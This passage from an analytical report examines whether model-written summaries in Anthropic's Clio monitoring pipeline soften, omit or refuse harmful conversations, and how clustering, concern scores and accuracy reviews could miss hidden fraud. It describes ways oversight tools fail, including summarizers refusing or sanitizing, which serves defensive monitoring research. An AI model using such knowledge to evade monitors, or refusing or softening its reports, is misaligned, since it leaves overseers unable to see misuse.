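On implicit hate speech, Sentence-BERT scored only 1.2 percentage points above the word baseline. Clio's embedding model is related to Sentence-BERT but could score differently. Embeddings built from large language models, such as GTE-Qwen, did better overall, but even the best model in the study got about a third of the hate speech examples wrong.

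Sun and colleagues attribute embedding models' trouble with implied meaning to their training data. The models learn mostly from paraphrases, pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other, and questions matched with relevant documents. Training on these examples teaches them to match texts by topic and wording. The data rarely includes two texts that look alike but imply different things, such as a kind message to an aunt and a manipulative one.

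K-means may use hints even less than these results suggest. A classifier trained on embeddings can learn to rely on the few numbers that distinguish hateful texts from harmless ones. K-means has no labels to learn from and gives all 768 numbers equal weight, so a strong difference in topic can easily outweigh a faint difference in intent.

Research on euphemisms is older and concerns single words or phrases. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) explains why early word embeddings handled them badly. Those embeddings gave each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, so the many sentences about frozen water outweighed the few in which "ice" meant a drug. Newer models, including the kind Clio uses, take the rest of the sentence into account. *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task* (2022) suggests that large language models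 probably have some knowledge of euphemisms, because many are common expressions.

But context only helps if the summary includes it. If a summary mentions only that the user asked where to buy ice, nothing in it would lead the embedding model to place it near other drug requests.

The summarizer therefore has to do most of the interpreting and restate hints in plain words. A summary such as "Messages that use guilt and fear to obtain a relative's savings" shares vocabulary with other descriptions of coercion, so even a modest embedding model can place it near them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar approach as an alternative to their own position, in which language models handle implied meaning and embeddings stay fast and general.

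Refusals are much easier to recognize than hints, because they use stock phrases. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained classifiers to tell ChatGPT's refusals from its other responses. A logistic regression based on short phrases was right 90.6% of the time, and BERT, a small language model, 96.5%. Strong signs of a refusal included "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model". These shared phrases make it more plausible that summarizer refusals would cluster together, but the study didn't test that.

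The wording of a refusal could also matter. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) describes a classifier that sorts refusals into categories using only their embeddings, which can work only if the embeddings differ by category. A refusal that names the harm, such as the one in the savings example, might therefore be embedded near genuine descriptions of fraud, where an analyst could find it, instead of among generic apologies.

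### Clustering summaries and clustering full texts

Embedding the full conversations might be better, since summaries lose information. A test in *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2024) offers some support for this. The researchers grouped two collections of documents, CSTR and SyskillWebert, using either the full texts or summaries of up to five sentences, and compared the groups with the documents' known categories. The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

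| Embeddings | CSTR, full text | CSTR, summaries | SyskillWebert, full text | SyskillWebert, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Summaries gave worse results in six of the eight comparisons. The researchers suspect that the summaries left out details needed to tell the categories apart. They attribute the poor results with Llama 2 and Falcon, which wrote their own summaries, to the models' limited ability to capture the source texts. With OpenAI's embeddings, for which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the summaries, scores fell by 0.03 and 0.11.

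These are old models, and the prompt asked only for the key points of a document. The researchers also lacked the computing power to test larger collections or other prompts. Clio's summarizer answers a specific question about a conversation, which could make its summaries more useful for grouping than general summaries.

The full text of the savings conversation consists mostly of an explanation of bank transfers and five affectionate messages, so its embedding might be close to those of banking questions or family greetings. A faithful summary leaves most of this out and states the aim, which would put the conversation near other attempts to exploit someone. Summarizing can therefore make harm easier to find even though it can't add information, but a softened summary loses this advantage.

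Whether summaries help also depends on what the groups are for. *CALLIOPE* notes that movie reviews labeled by sentiment are a poor test for a system meant to group them by genre. Similarly, a test that scores groups against topic labels can't show whether summaries help to group conversations by harm.

*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) presents k-LLMmeans, a method in which a language model summarizes the texts in a cluster and the summary's embedding becomes the cluster's center. With GPT-4o writing the summaries, the method outperformed traditional algorithms on four datasets. Each text keeps its own embedding, so a bad summary can move a center but can't erase what a text contained. Still, a summary of a mostly innocent cluster would mostly describe innocent texts, so the method may not help much in finding rare misuse.

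Standard measures of cluster quality wouldn't reveal a softened summary. A common one, the silhouette score, is calculated for each point as:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance from the others in its cluster, and b is its average distance from the points in the nearest other cluster. If a softened fraud summary has an average distance of 0.2 from the family-finance summaries and 0.6 from the next cluster, its score is 0.67, where 1 is the best possible. The score is high because the summary's inaccurate wording places it close to the family-finance summaries. *CALLIOPE* warns that such measures tend to favor methods that form clusters from the same embeddings.

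### Softening in one way or in many

The effect of softening depends on how consistent it is. Suppose the summarizer described every savings fraud as "The user asked for affectionate messages to an older relative about money." The summaries would still be close together and could form a cluster with an innocent title. If no innocent conversation received the same description, it would still distinguish the frauds from other conversations. An analyst who wondered why so many people wanted these messages could open a few conversations and discover the fraud. The spam network shows this can work, since its harmless-looking requests still formed a cluster that drew attention.

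Consistently softening summaries is more dangerous when many innocent users make similar requests. For example, the explicit role-play network's conversations could go unnoticed among those of novelists and students.

When summaries soften similar cases in different ways, the cases scatter across clusters. One fraud is summarized as a question about family finances, another as a heartfelt letter, and others as advice on elder care or bank transfers. If 200 frauds are divided evenly among 20 large clusters, each cluster gains only ten conversations, so no cluster looks unusual and nobody sees that there are 200 frauds.

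An automated network that sends the same prompt from many accounts will probably get similar summaries, because Clio's summarizer ran at a low temperature. People who commit the same fraud independently will describe it in their own words, so their summaries are more likely to scatter.

K-means can also hide a small group whose summaries do differ from their neighbors. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains that the algorithm tends to produce clusters of similar size. With two clusters, making the k-means sum as small as possible is equivalent to making this quantity as large as possible:

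N₁N₂ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

With two clusters, the k-means objective amounts to maximizing N₁N₂‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of points in the clusters and μ₁ and μ₂ are their centers. For 5,000 conversations, an even split gives N₁N₂ = 2,500 × 2,500, or 6,250,000. Separating 80 frauds from the other 4,920 conversations gives only 393,600, about a sixteenth as much. Separating the frauds would therefore score better than an even split only if it put the centers about four times as far apart. With thousands of clusters, a small group can more easily get its own, but the bias toward similar sizes can remain.

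He proposes a version of k-means in which the points around one center push other centers away, so that the centers don't crowd into the largest group. Across 20 datasets, it was competitive with other methods on balanced data and significantly better on imbalanced data. It could help separate a small group whose summaries are distinctive, but not frauds whose summaries are the same as everyone else's.

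### One run with 200 frauds

In a hypothetical run of 100,000 conversations, 200 are versions of the savings fraud. The summarizer describes 120 of them plainly, and these form a cluster called "Pressure elderly relatives to hand over savings". It describes the other 80 in softer terms, and they are all grouped into a family-finance cluster of 5,000 conversations.

To name the family-finance cluster, Claude receives 50 of its summaries at random. The probability that none of them comes from a fraud is approximately:

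(1 − 80/5,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.45

The sample therefore contains none of the frauds about 45% of the time. On average it contains 0.8 of them, and any it includes read as benign. Even a plainly worded fraud summary might not change the cluster's name, because Clio's prompt specifies a name that reflects most of the statements "rather than reflecting only one or two".

The cluster would go under a heading such as personal finance in the hierarchy. Clio's slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harm makes no difference, because the description no longer mentions any harm.

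Analysts who find the plainly named cluster will count 120 frauds instead of 200. They may recover some of the other 80 by tracing accounts, since a person who tried the fraud several times might have conversations in both clusters. They won't find anyone whose only attempt is in the family-finance cluster.

Distorted summaries can also create false trends. If Anthropic switched to a summarizer that softened 160 of the 200 frauds, the named cluster would shrink from 120 conversations to 40. Fraud would seem to have fallen by two thirds, although users' behavior hadn't changed.

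A real run might use smaller clusters. Tamkin and colleagues assume an average of 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate. At that size, the 5,000 conversations would form about 50 clusters. If the softened fraud summaries were spread evenly, each cluster would contain one or two. If similar wording grouped them together, they might make up most of one cluster, but that cluster's title would still be benign.

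Omissions and fabrications can also put conversations in the wrong cluster. If a summary leaves out the chemistry student's question about toxic gas, the conversation is grouped with other coursework. If a summary includes a made-up motive for someone who asked about power of attorney, the conversation may be grouped with frauds. If a summary includes a false statement that the assistant refused to help with a fraud, the conversation might still be in the right cluster, because the rest of the summary describes the fraud, but a count of successful frauds based on the summaries would be too low.

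### How the concern score can expose a bland summary

The concern score comes from the conversation itself, so a softened summary doesn't change it. Human raters also ranked conversations in much the same order as the scores.

The score helps only if someone looks at it in a useful form. Suppose the 80 hidden frauds have an average score of 4.5 and the other 4,920 conversations an average of 1.2. The cluster's mean is:

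(80 × 4.5 + 4,920 × 1.2) / 5,000 ≈ 1.25

An analyst who colored Clio's map by mean score would see almost no difference between the family-finance cluster and one without fraud. Tamkin and colleagues omitted clusters scoring below 1.75 from their published chart of concern scores to make it easier to read. The family-finance cluster would need about 833 fraud conversations, or one in six, to reach 1.75.

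Individual scores are much more informative. Suppose all 80 frauds and 1% of the innocent conversations in the cluster score 4 or 5. A list of high scores would contain 80 frauds and about 49 false alarms, so roughly 62% of the list would be frauds. The share of high scores would also be useful, because it would be 2.6% in this cluster and 1% in a similar cluster without fraud. An interface could show that share next to the mean.

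Individual scores could also help find isolated cases. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. That limitation comes from the clustering, whereas a conversation can score 5 without resembling any other. Someone would still have to search for the high scores.

The score can also help reviewers find innocent conversations with alarming summaries. If 30 innocent people with an average score of 1.2 end up in the named cluster with the 120 frauds, the cluster's mean score drops from 4.5 to 3.84. A reviewer who sorted that cluster by score would find the innocent people at the bottom.

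### Comparing concern scores with safety classifiers

Anthropic has used concern scores to look for errors in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from the consumer version of Claude, dated October 31 to November 13, 2024, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each one. They compared each cluster's mean score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

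The correlation between concern scores and flag rates across clusters was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a simple linear model, concern scores therefore account for about half of the variation in flag rates (0.71 squared is about 0.5). The comparison used cluster averages, so it doesn't show how often the two methods agreed about a particular conversation.

The disagreements between scores and flags were more useful than their correlation. A cluster with high scores and few flags suggested the classifiers were missing something. Tamkin and colleagues found the missed flags in extreme fiction and role-play this way. The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, although Anthropic's rules prohibited it. A missed flag doesn't mean Claude produced the harmful content, since Claude may have refused.

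The researchers looked for the opposite error by clustering flagged conversations and examining the clusters with low concern scores. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because the amount of personal information in résumés made the requests resemble attempts to track someone. They had also flagged security-related programming questions and conversations about choosing profile pictures.

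This comparison shows that a second measurement can reveal what another safeguard missed, but not that concern scores catch softened summaries. The classifiers had missed some of the extreme fiction, but the cluster's title described it plainly, so the summaries had evidently kept the harmful content. To find softened summaries, an analyst would have to look for individual high scores in innocently titled clusters, even if the cluster's average is low.

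### When the summary and the score are both wrong

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer when they judged the classifiers. But Claude models produced both the scores and the summaries. Models from one company may have similar training data and apply similar standards for what counts as harmful, so the score and the summary could both be wrong about the same conversation.

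The savings fraud is a plausible example because the messages are affectionate and the user never threatens violence. Clio's scoring prompt gives "explicit threats of violence or illegal activities" as its example of a 5, and a heated but civil political debate as its example of a 2. A model that misread the messages as family affection could write a bland summary and also give a score of 1 or 2.

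The size of the problem depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. In the invented run, the summarizer softens 40% of the 200 frauds. Suppose the scorer gives low scores to 10% of the 200. If the errors were independent, both models would miss 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of the frauds, or 8 conversations. If the summarizer softened every fraud that the scorer missed, both would miss 20. Each model's error rate is the same in both cases, so measuring the models separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

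Tamkin and colleagues mention correlated failures as a risk for Clio's privacy safeguards, and they tested the whole pipeline on synthetic conversations partly because such tests can reveal related errors in different stages. They don't report how often a bland summary and a low concern score occur together. Using another company's model for the scores might reduce the overlap, though models from different companies could still make some of the same mistakes.

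## What published tests on harmful conversations found

Most research on softening and omission uses paraphrases, news or care records. Anthropic has checked Clio's summaries against real conversations, including harmful ones, and raters judged 98% of the summaries of flagged conversations accurate. This is the strongest published evidence against the idea that Clio's summaries generally sanitize. But it comes from only 100 conversations, all of which a safety tool had already flagged.

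### The manual review of 200 conversations

Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 200 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude. They took random samples of 100 from all conversations and 100 from those whose last turn Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. Raters compared each conversation with its summary and judged "whether the summary accurately reflects the exchange." They accepted 93 summaries in the first sample and 98 in the flagged sample. If the summarizer often hid harm, raters should have accepted fewer summaries of flagged conversations.

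Samples of 100 leave some uncertainty. The 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true share when raters accept a share p of n summaries:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The simpler textbook formula would put the upper limit for 98 out of 100 above 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 86.3% to 96.6% for the random conversations and from 93.0% to 99.4% for the flagged ones. The true error rate for flagged conversations could therefore be from about 0.6% to 7%, or about 60 to 700 inaccurate summaries per 10,000 conversations.

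Raters in the review found nine inaccurate Clio summaries, seven of random conversations and two of flagged ones. If both groups had the same true error rate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time, so the review doesn't show that Clio summarizes harmful conversations better than ordinary ones.

The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, which is the opposite of sanitizing. Clio's instruction to be specific about harm may partly explain this. But the whole review found nine inaccurate summaries, so this pattern probably comes from a handful of cases.

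### Harm that the review could have missed

The flagged half of the sample contained only conversations that a safety tool had caught. Such tools work best on obvious harm, which is probably also the easiest to summarize. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in the unconstrained role-play cluster. A fraud carried out through affectionate messages to an aunt might easily go unflagged too.

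A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a run contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and the safety tools flag 600 of them. If 98% of the summaries are accurate for the flagged conversations but only 75% for the other 400, the overall accuracy is:

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.888

The error rate would be 11%, not 2%, and the flagged half of the review would look the same. The random half could include unflagged harm, but it was too small to reveal much. If one conversation in 200 contained such harm, a random sample of 100 would contain none about 61% of the time.

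Some of the 100 flagged conversations were probably harmless, since the classifiers also flagged résumés and game statistics by mistake. An accurate summary of a résumé request doesn't show how the model summarizes harmful content. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many of the conversations were false alarms, so the test probably covered fewer than 100 harmful conversations, but the exact number is unknown.

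They also don't break down the results by type of harm. If five of the flagged conversations were about weapons and raters accepted all five summaries, the Wilson interval for the acceptance rate on weapons would still extend down to 57%, so a summarizer that fails on two in five such conversations could pass a test of this size.

Another limitation is that the flagged conversations were chosen because their last turn was flagged, so the harm came at the end of the transcript or continued until then. Ramnath and colleagues found that a model summarizing chats most often skipped turns in the middle. The chemistry student who asks about a toxic gas and then returns to coursework would have been in the flagged half only if the last turn had also set off the safety tools.

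The raters judged whether summaries were accurate. One person could reasonably accept "the user asked for help communicating with a family member about finances" as an accurate summary of the savings conversation, while another could reject it as misleading. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many raters judged each summary or how often raters agreed, so it's hard to know how strict they were about vague wording. Their review of cluster titles offers some reassurance, because those reviewers counted vagueness as an inaccuracy.

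### Cluster titles and concern scores

For that second review, Tamkin and colleagues examined 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters, 100 from random conversations and 83 from flagged ones. They separately reviewed a similar number of higher-level clusters. The table shows how often raters judged summaries and titles accurate, with Wilson intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

| What raters judged | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
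|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 93% (86.3–96.6%) | 98% (93.0–99.4%) |
| Cluster titles | 99% (94.6–99.8%) | 96% (89.9–98.8%) |
| Higher-level cluster titles | 95% (88.8–97.8%) | 99% (93.6–99.8%) |

The most common fault in the flagged clusters' titles was vagueness about the type of harm, but only about three of the 83 titles (4%) were faulty. This suggests where Clio goes wrong, but there are too few faulty titles to measure how often it is vague.

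The reviewers also found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. They may have judged this from the summaries, since Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a title about improving existing code that fits a conversation "summarized as" a request to restructure a game's rules engine. If so, the reviewers would have accepted a fraud summarized as a family-finance question in a family-finance cluster. The 3% would then measure errors in clustering but not in the summaries.

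Tamkin and colleagues used the same 200 conversations to test the concern score. People rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with the model's using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.84, which is high.

A rank correlation doesn't show whether a model rates everything too low. If people gave four conversations scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model gave them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the model underrated every conversation. Tamkin and colleagues chose this measure because they use the scores only to compare conversations. An analyst who decided to read every conversation with a score of 4 or 5 would also need the model's scores to match people's scores.

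Drawing half of the conversations from the flagged group probably raised the correlation, because it gave the sample many clear contrasts between harmful and harmless conversations. In ordinary traffic, most conversations would score 1 or 2, so small disagreements would affect the ranking more.

### Synthetic conversations with known topics

Besides manually reviewing individual stages, Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. They wrote a list of broad categories and had a "helpful-only" version of Claude (presumably one with little or no training to refuse) suggest narrower topics within each. Claude then wrote prompts on those topics, varying their length, tone and language, and replied as if a real user had sent them.

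This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations in 20 categories, such as financial planning, and 19,488 concerning ones in 18 categories, such as illegal drug manufacturing. Both sets were evenly divided among 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations as usual. The researchers then gave Clio the original list of categories and had it assign each cluster to the best-fitting category.

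Clio put 94% of the ordinary conversations in the right category, compared with 84% of the concerning ones. It misplaced about 1,170 ordinary conversations and 3,120 concerning ones. Random guessing would have been right about 5% of the time.

Sanitized summaries could explain the ten-point drop on harmful material, and Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness is a likely cause. They also give two other explanations. One is that evasiveness damaged the test data too. If Claude was supposed to write a request for a drug recipe and instead wrote a question about drug policy, a faithful summary would lead Clio to a different category from the intended one, and the test would count that as an error. The other is that some of the concerning categories overlap. A conversation about the government hiding a miracle cure could belong under fringe conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific health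 practices.

The later stages could also have caused much of the gap. Clio assigned whole clusters to categories, so one wrong assignment miscategorized every conversation in the cluster. With about 100 conversations per cluster, the concerning set would form about 195 clusters. Wrong assignments for 20 of those would account for the ten-point gap, even if every summary were perfect.

The test could also have missed sanitizing, because all 18 categories for the concerning set described something concerning. If Clio had softened every request for a drug recipe to "a question about chemical synthesis", illegal drug manufacturing would still have been the closest category, and the test would have counted the conversations as correct. In real use, Clio would group those summaries with summaries of chemistry students' conversations. The 84% is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of harmful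 conversations that Clio summarized faithfully, which could be higher or lower.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran a less formal version of the test, which gives a better idea of whether the harm survived. They ran Clio on the same conversations but let it create and name its own categories. For the 763 conversations about cheating at school or university, the most common category was "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection", followed by one on unethical research and falsified results. Most conversations that glorified violence went to categories that the researchers considered reasonable, including some about extremist, racist and terrorist organizations. The harm is explicit in these names, so it must have been explicit in many of the summaries behind them.

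However, every conversation in that run was meant to be concerning. On a real platform, most conversations are innocent, so a softened summary of a harmful one would be harder to distinguish from the thousands of harmless summaries around it. Even in the ordinary set, Clio grouped many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", so a heading can be too broad to be useful even when the summarizer isn't avoiding harmful content.

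Tamkin and colleagues report results by language only for the ordinary set, where accuracy varied little, from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English. These results don't show whether Clio describes a threat written in Georgian as clearly as one written in English.

### Summaries of computer use

The other published test of summaries on harmful material covers Anthropic's system for monitoring computer use. Its summaries scored 96% for accuracy and 98% for completeness. These scores are similar to Clio's, but the task was harder because a single interaction could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, which the summarizer reduced to a few hundred.

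Sumers and colleagues describe their test material as a diversified sample of real use and internal red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the system. The red-teaming probably supplied most of the seriously harmful material, because the worst behavior they had seen from actual users was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Staff who imitate criminals may also make more direct requests than real criminals do, and direct requests are easier to summarize.

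Sumers and colleagues don't give the sample size, which strongly affects how precise the 98% figure is. With 50 interactions, 98% would mean one incomplete summary, and the Wilson interval would run from 89.5% to 99.6%. With 1,000 interactions, the interval would run from 96.9% to 98.7%.

The system then combines these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the reports' quality is harder to measure because they contain more abstract inferences. They checked the reports during ordinary work. A reviewer read a report and, if it seemed to describe a violation, opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but publish no figures.

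This procedure is good at exposing false alarms but much worse at exposing sanitized reports. A reviewer who opens the interactions will see whether the report exaggerated, but has no reason to open them if the report makes a fraudster look innocent.

Sumers and colleagues also measured the system's harm classifications by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged users who really were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful users whom the system flagged:

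precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Recall is the share of harmful users that the system flagged. Suppose there are 100 harmful users and the reports hide what 30 of them did. The reviewers confirm the other 70 and never learn about the 30, so they calculate a recall of 70/70, or 100%, when the true figure is 70%. Sumers and colleagues compared the system's classifications with judgments from this review process, so their recall, which they don't publish, may be inflated in the same way.

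The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically cover them. This one observation suggests that the summaries kept harmful content beyond what the instructions listed, because a summarizer that reported only the listed harms or avoided alarming subjects would have missed these attempts.

### Checks with newer models

All of these accuracy figures come from 2024 models. Anthropic and outside researchers have since published several checks of similar systems, but apparently none compares a newer model's summaries of harmful chats with the chats themselves.

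The 2024 review tested only facets that describe a conversation's topic. In its guidance for the outside researchers who used Clio in 2026, Anthropic tells them not to cite the review's accuracy figures for facets that assess Claude's behavior or a user's emotional state. This warning seems to cover a facet that records whether Claude refused a request, so there is no published accuracy figure for one of the facts a monitor needs most.

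The guidance also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". Anthropic attributes this to its own prompts, which slightly favor clusters that describe harm, and to Claude's tendency to name a problem when asked for one. It doesn't report how often these exaggerations occur. They are evidence that cluster names don't generally soften harm, but the individual summaries could still understate it. If a few fraud conversations were summarized too mildly and grouped under family finance, the model would see little harm to exaggerate when describing that cluster.

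The 2024 review found most of its omissions in long conversations that covered several topics. Anthropic estimates that, as of May 2026, about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics.

In the same program, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers. Anthropic's announcement of the results (2026) reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories with real Claude conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than those conversations do. A summarizer that handles WildChat's harmful conversations well might therefore do worse on a company's own traffic.

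Clio's results included categories of misuse, so at least some harmful content remained in the clusters. Anthropic shared most of these categories but removed or edited those that explained how users got around its safeguards. In the Stanford data, redactions and removals affected 1.9% of clusters and 4.28% of conversations. Anyone using the published data to judge how well Clio preserves harmful content needs to account for these deliberate changes.

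Other checks concern everyday use. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, matched Claude conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks, then matched Clio's clusters to the same list. The two methods gave similar results for broad questions, such as how much different occupations use AI. This kind of comparison is insensitive to rare errors. If 80 frauds in 100,000 conversations moved to the wrong category, that category's share would change by only 0.08 percentage points.

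Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, came closer to testing the summaries themselves. They studied conversations from 2024 in which people uploaded images to Microsoft's Copilot, and used GPT-4o mini to summarize them in up to 50 words each. In an audit of 200 conversations, labels based on the summaries were about as good as labels based on the originals. The labels named the ability a task required, such as extracting text from an image. If a user uploaded a stranger's identity card and asked for the details to open an account in that person's name, the right label would still be text extraction, whether or not the summary mentioned the fraud.

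Studies of harmful uses don't always check model-written descriptions against the original conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, used Clio's framework on a sample of about 1.5 million interactions from December 2025. Automated classifiers processed the transcripts, and no human reviewed the raw content. This protects users' privacy, but it means nobody compared the resulting descriptions with the conversations.

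Outside researchers have mostly tested whether systems like Clio leak private information, rather than whether their summaries omit harmful content. *CLIOPATRA* and *CanaryBench* (2026) are two such privacy studies. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), researchers ran Clio's published prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a newer model than the one Anthropic had used, and looked for names left in the summaries. Outsiders can therefore test the prompt on current models.

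Some recent evidence covers harmful text other than chats with an assistant. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) used a model to name clusters of moderated posts from the social network Bluesky. Human reviewers saw each name with up to ten of the posts and found the names largely faithful to them. The model worked from the posts themselves, so the result supports the naming step of a pipeline like Clio's but doesn't test conversation summaries.

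*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) gives an idea of how well current models recognize harm when they can read the full conversation. The researchers planted messages in conversations between AI agents and asked other models to find them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 741 of the conversations (29%) and was right in the other 1,779. A summarizer that behaved like Claude Fable 5.1 would summarize most harmful conversations very well but refuse to summarize the rest.

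The researchers also made harmless decoys by changing names so that the facts no longer fit together. In one, the agents sent logs to Kestrel, but the maintenance concerned Harrow. Given the full transcripts, Astra scored a harmful conversation above a decoy 93% of the time, and a Gemini model did so 98% of the time. Clio bans proper nouns from its summaries, so a harmful conversation and its decoy could easily receive the same one.

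## How to check whether summaries keep the harm

A company can test its summarizer with a few hundred conversations whose harms it already knows. One person looks for the harm in a conversation, another looks for it in the summary, and the company counts how often the harm is missing from the summary. Outsiders can run the same test with Clio's published prompt, though their results would apply to the model they chose and not necessarily to Clio.

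### Choosing the conversations

The harmful conversations should vary in category, language, length and explicitness. Some should be long, with one dangerous request in the middle, like the chemistry student's. Others should contain a harm that nobody states openly, like the affectionate messages to the aunt. These features should vary independently. If all the long conversations were about fraud, a poor result for fraud might only mean that the summarizer handles long conversations badly.

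The test also needs harmless conversations that share a topic and vocabulary with the harmful ones. For the savings fraud, this could be a conversation in which a user asks for kind messages reminding an aunt to pay her own care-home fees. Without harmless conversations, a summarizer that described every conversation as a crime would get a perfect score.

Someone should read each conversation before the test to confirm that it contains the intended harm. This matters most for conversations written by a model, since Tamkin and colleagues suspected that Claude's evasiveness had weakened their test data.

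The summarizer should then run as it does in production, with the same model, prompt, temperature and length limit. Refusals and blank answers count as failures to preserve the harm.

### Judging the conversation and the summary separately

No rater should see both a conversation and its summary, because a rater who has read about the aunt in the conversation will recognize her as the summary's "family member". Raters should see harmful and harmless texts in random order and name any harm they see. An answer counts only if it matches the known harm, so a suspicious rater can't score well by guessing.

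In an invented test of 400 harmful conversations, raters recognize the harm in 360 of the full texts and 270 of the summaries:

| | Recognized from summary | Not recognized from summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized from conversation | 262 | 98 | 360 |
| Not recognized from conversation | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 270 | 130 | 400 |

The summaries retained 262 of the 360 recognizable harms, or 72.8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 68% to 77%. Dividing 270 by 360 would give 75%, which is too high because the 270 includes eight harms that raters found only in the summaries. Someone should read those eight, because a good summary can make a harm clearer by leaving out distracting material, but a summary can also exaggerate.

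McNemar's test shows whether the difference between conversations and summaries could be due to chance. It ignores the 262 harms that raters recognized both times and the 32 they missed both times, because summarizing changed nothing there. That leaves 98 lost harms and 8 gained ones. If summaries were no worse than conversations, losses and gains would be equally likely, like heads and tails, so each should number about 53. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is:

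(b − c)² / (b + c) = (98 − 8)² / 106 ≈ 76.4

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a value of 76 almost never. But the test doesn't measure how much harm the summaries hide. With 50 losses and 50 gains, the statistic would be zero even though 50 harms had disappeared, so the retained share is the more important result.

Some of the 98 losses may come from raters disagreeing about the same text rather than from the summarizer. To check this, a second group of raters can read the 360 full conversations. If they miss the harm in 18, roughly 18 of the 98 losses could come from such disagreement.

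The results should also be broken down by category, with refusals in their own column. The 98 losses might look like this:

| Category | Recognized from conversation | Retained in summary | Lost | Lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 95 | 88 (93%) | 7 | 5 |
| Malware | 92 | 75 (82%) | 17 | 4 |
| Harassment | 90 | 61 (68%) | 29 | 3 |
| Fraud | 83 | 38 (46%) | 45 | 0 |

The overall figure of 73% would hide the loss of more than half of the fraud conversations. The two categories also need different remedies. Most of the lost weapons conversations are cases where the model refused to write a summary, which a different prompt or model might prevent. None of the fraud conversations were lost to refusals, so the company would have to read those summaries to find out whether they softened the request, omitted it or invented something.

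Raters also need to read harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones, along with their summaries. If they see harm in 10 of 400 such conversations but in 40 of the 400 summaries, the summarizer is making innocent people look suspicious.

### Why a toxicity score is a poor substitute

A faithful summary in neutral language can score as harmless on a toxicity classifier, as the anthrax example would. A drop in score from a conversation to its summary therefore doesn't by itself show that the summary left out the harm, although this check would take far fewer resources.

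Rewriting can make text less offensive while keeping most of its content. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), models rewrote toxic Chinese text to make it less offensive. In single-turn conversations, a classifier accepted about 80% of GPT-4o's rewrites, and the rewrites scored 98.6% for preserving the content. A company that took a lower toxicity score to mean the harm was gone would have been wrong about most of these rewrites.

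A language model used as a judge may have a milder form of this problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier research in which such judges relied more on malicious phrasing than on whether a text contained harmful knowledge. In the paired test, such a judge would detect the harm in a threatening conversation but miss it in a calm, accurate summary, so the summarizer would look worse than it is.

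A company can measure how often the judge misses harm described in neutral language by giving it 50 faithful summaries that people have written that way. If the judge detects the harm in only 40, the company needs to improve the judge's prompt or replace the judge before using it to conclude that the summarizer left out harm.

### Checking summaries against key facts

The paired test shows that a harm has disappeared but not which detail was missing. The method that Song and colleagues call FineSurE can supply this. It has two steps, and a language model can do both:

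1. Compare each summary sentence with the source, and label it as correct or as containing one of several types of error.
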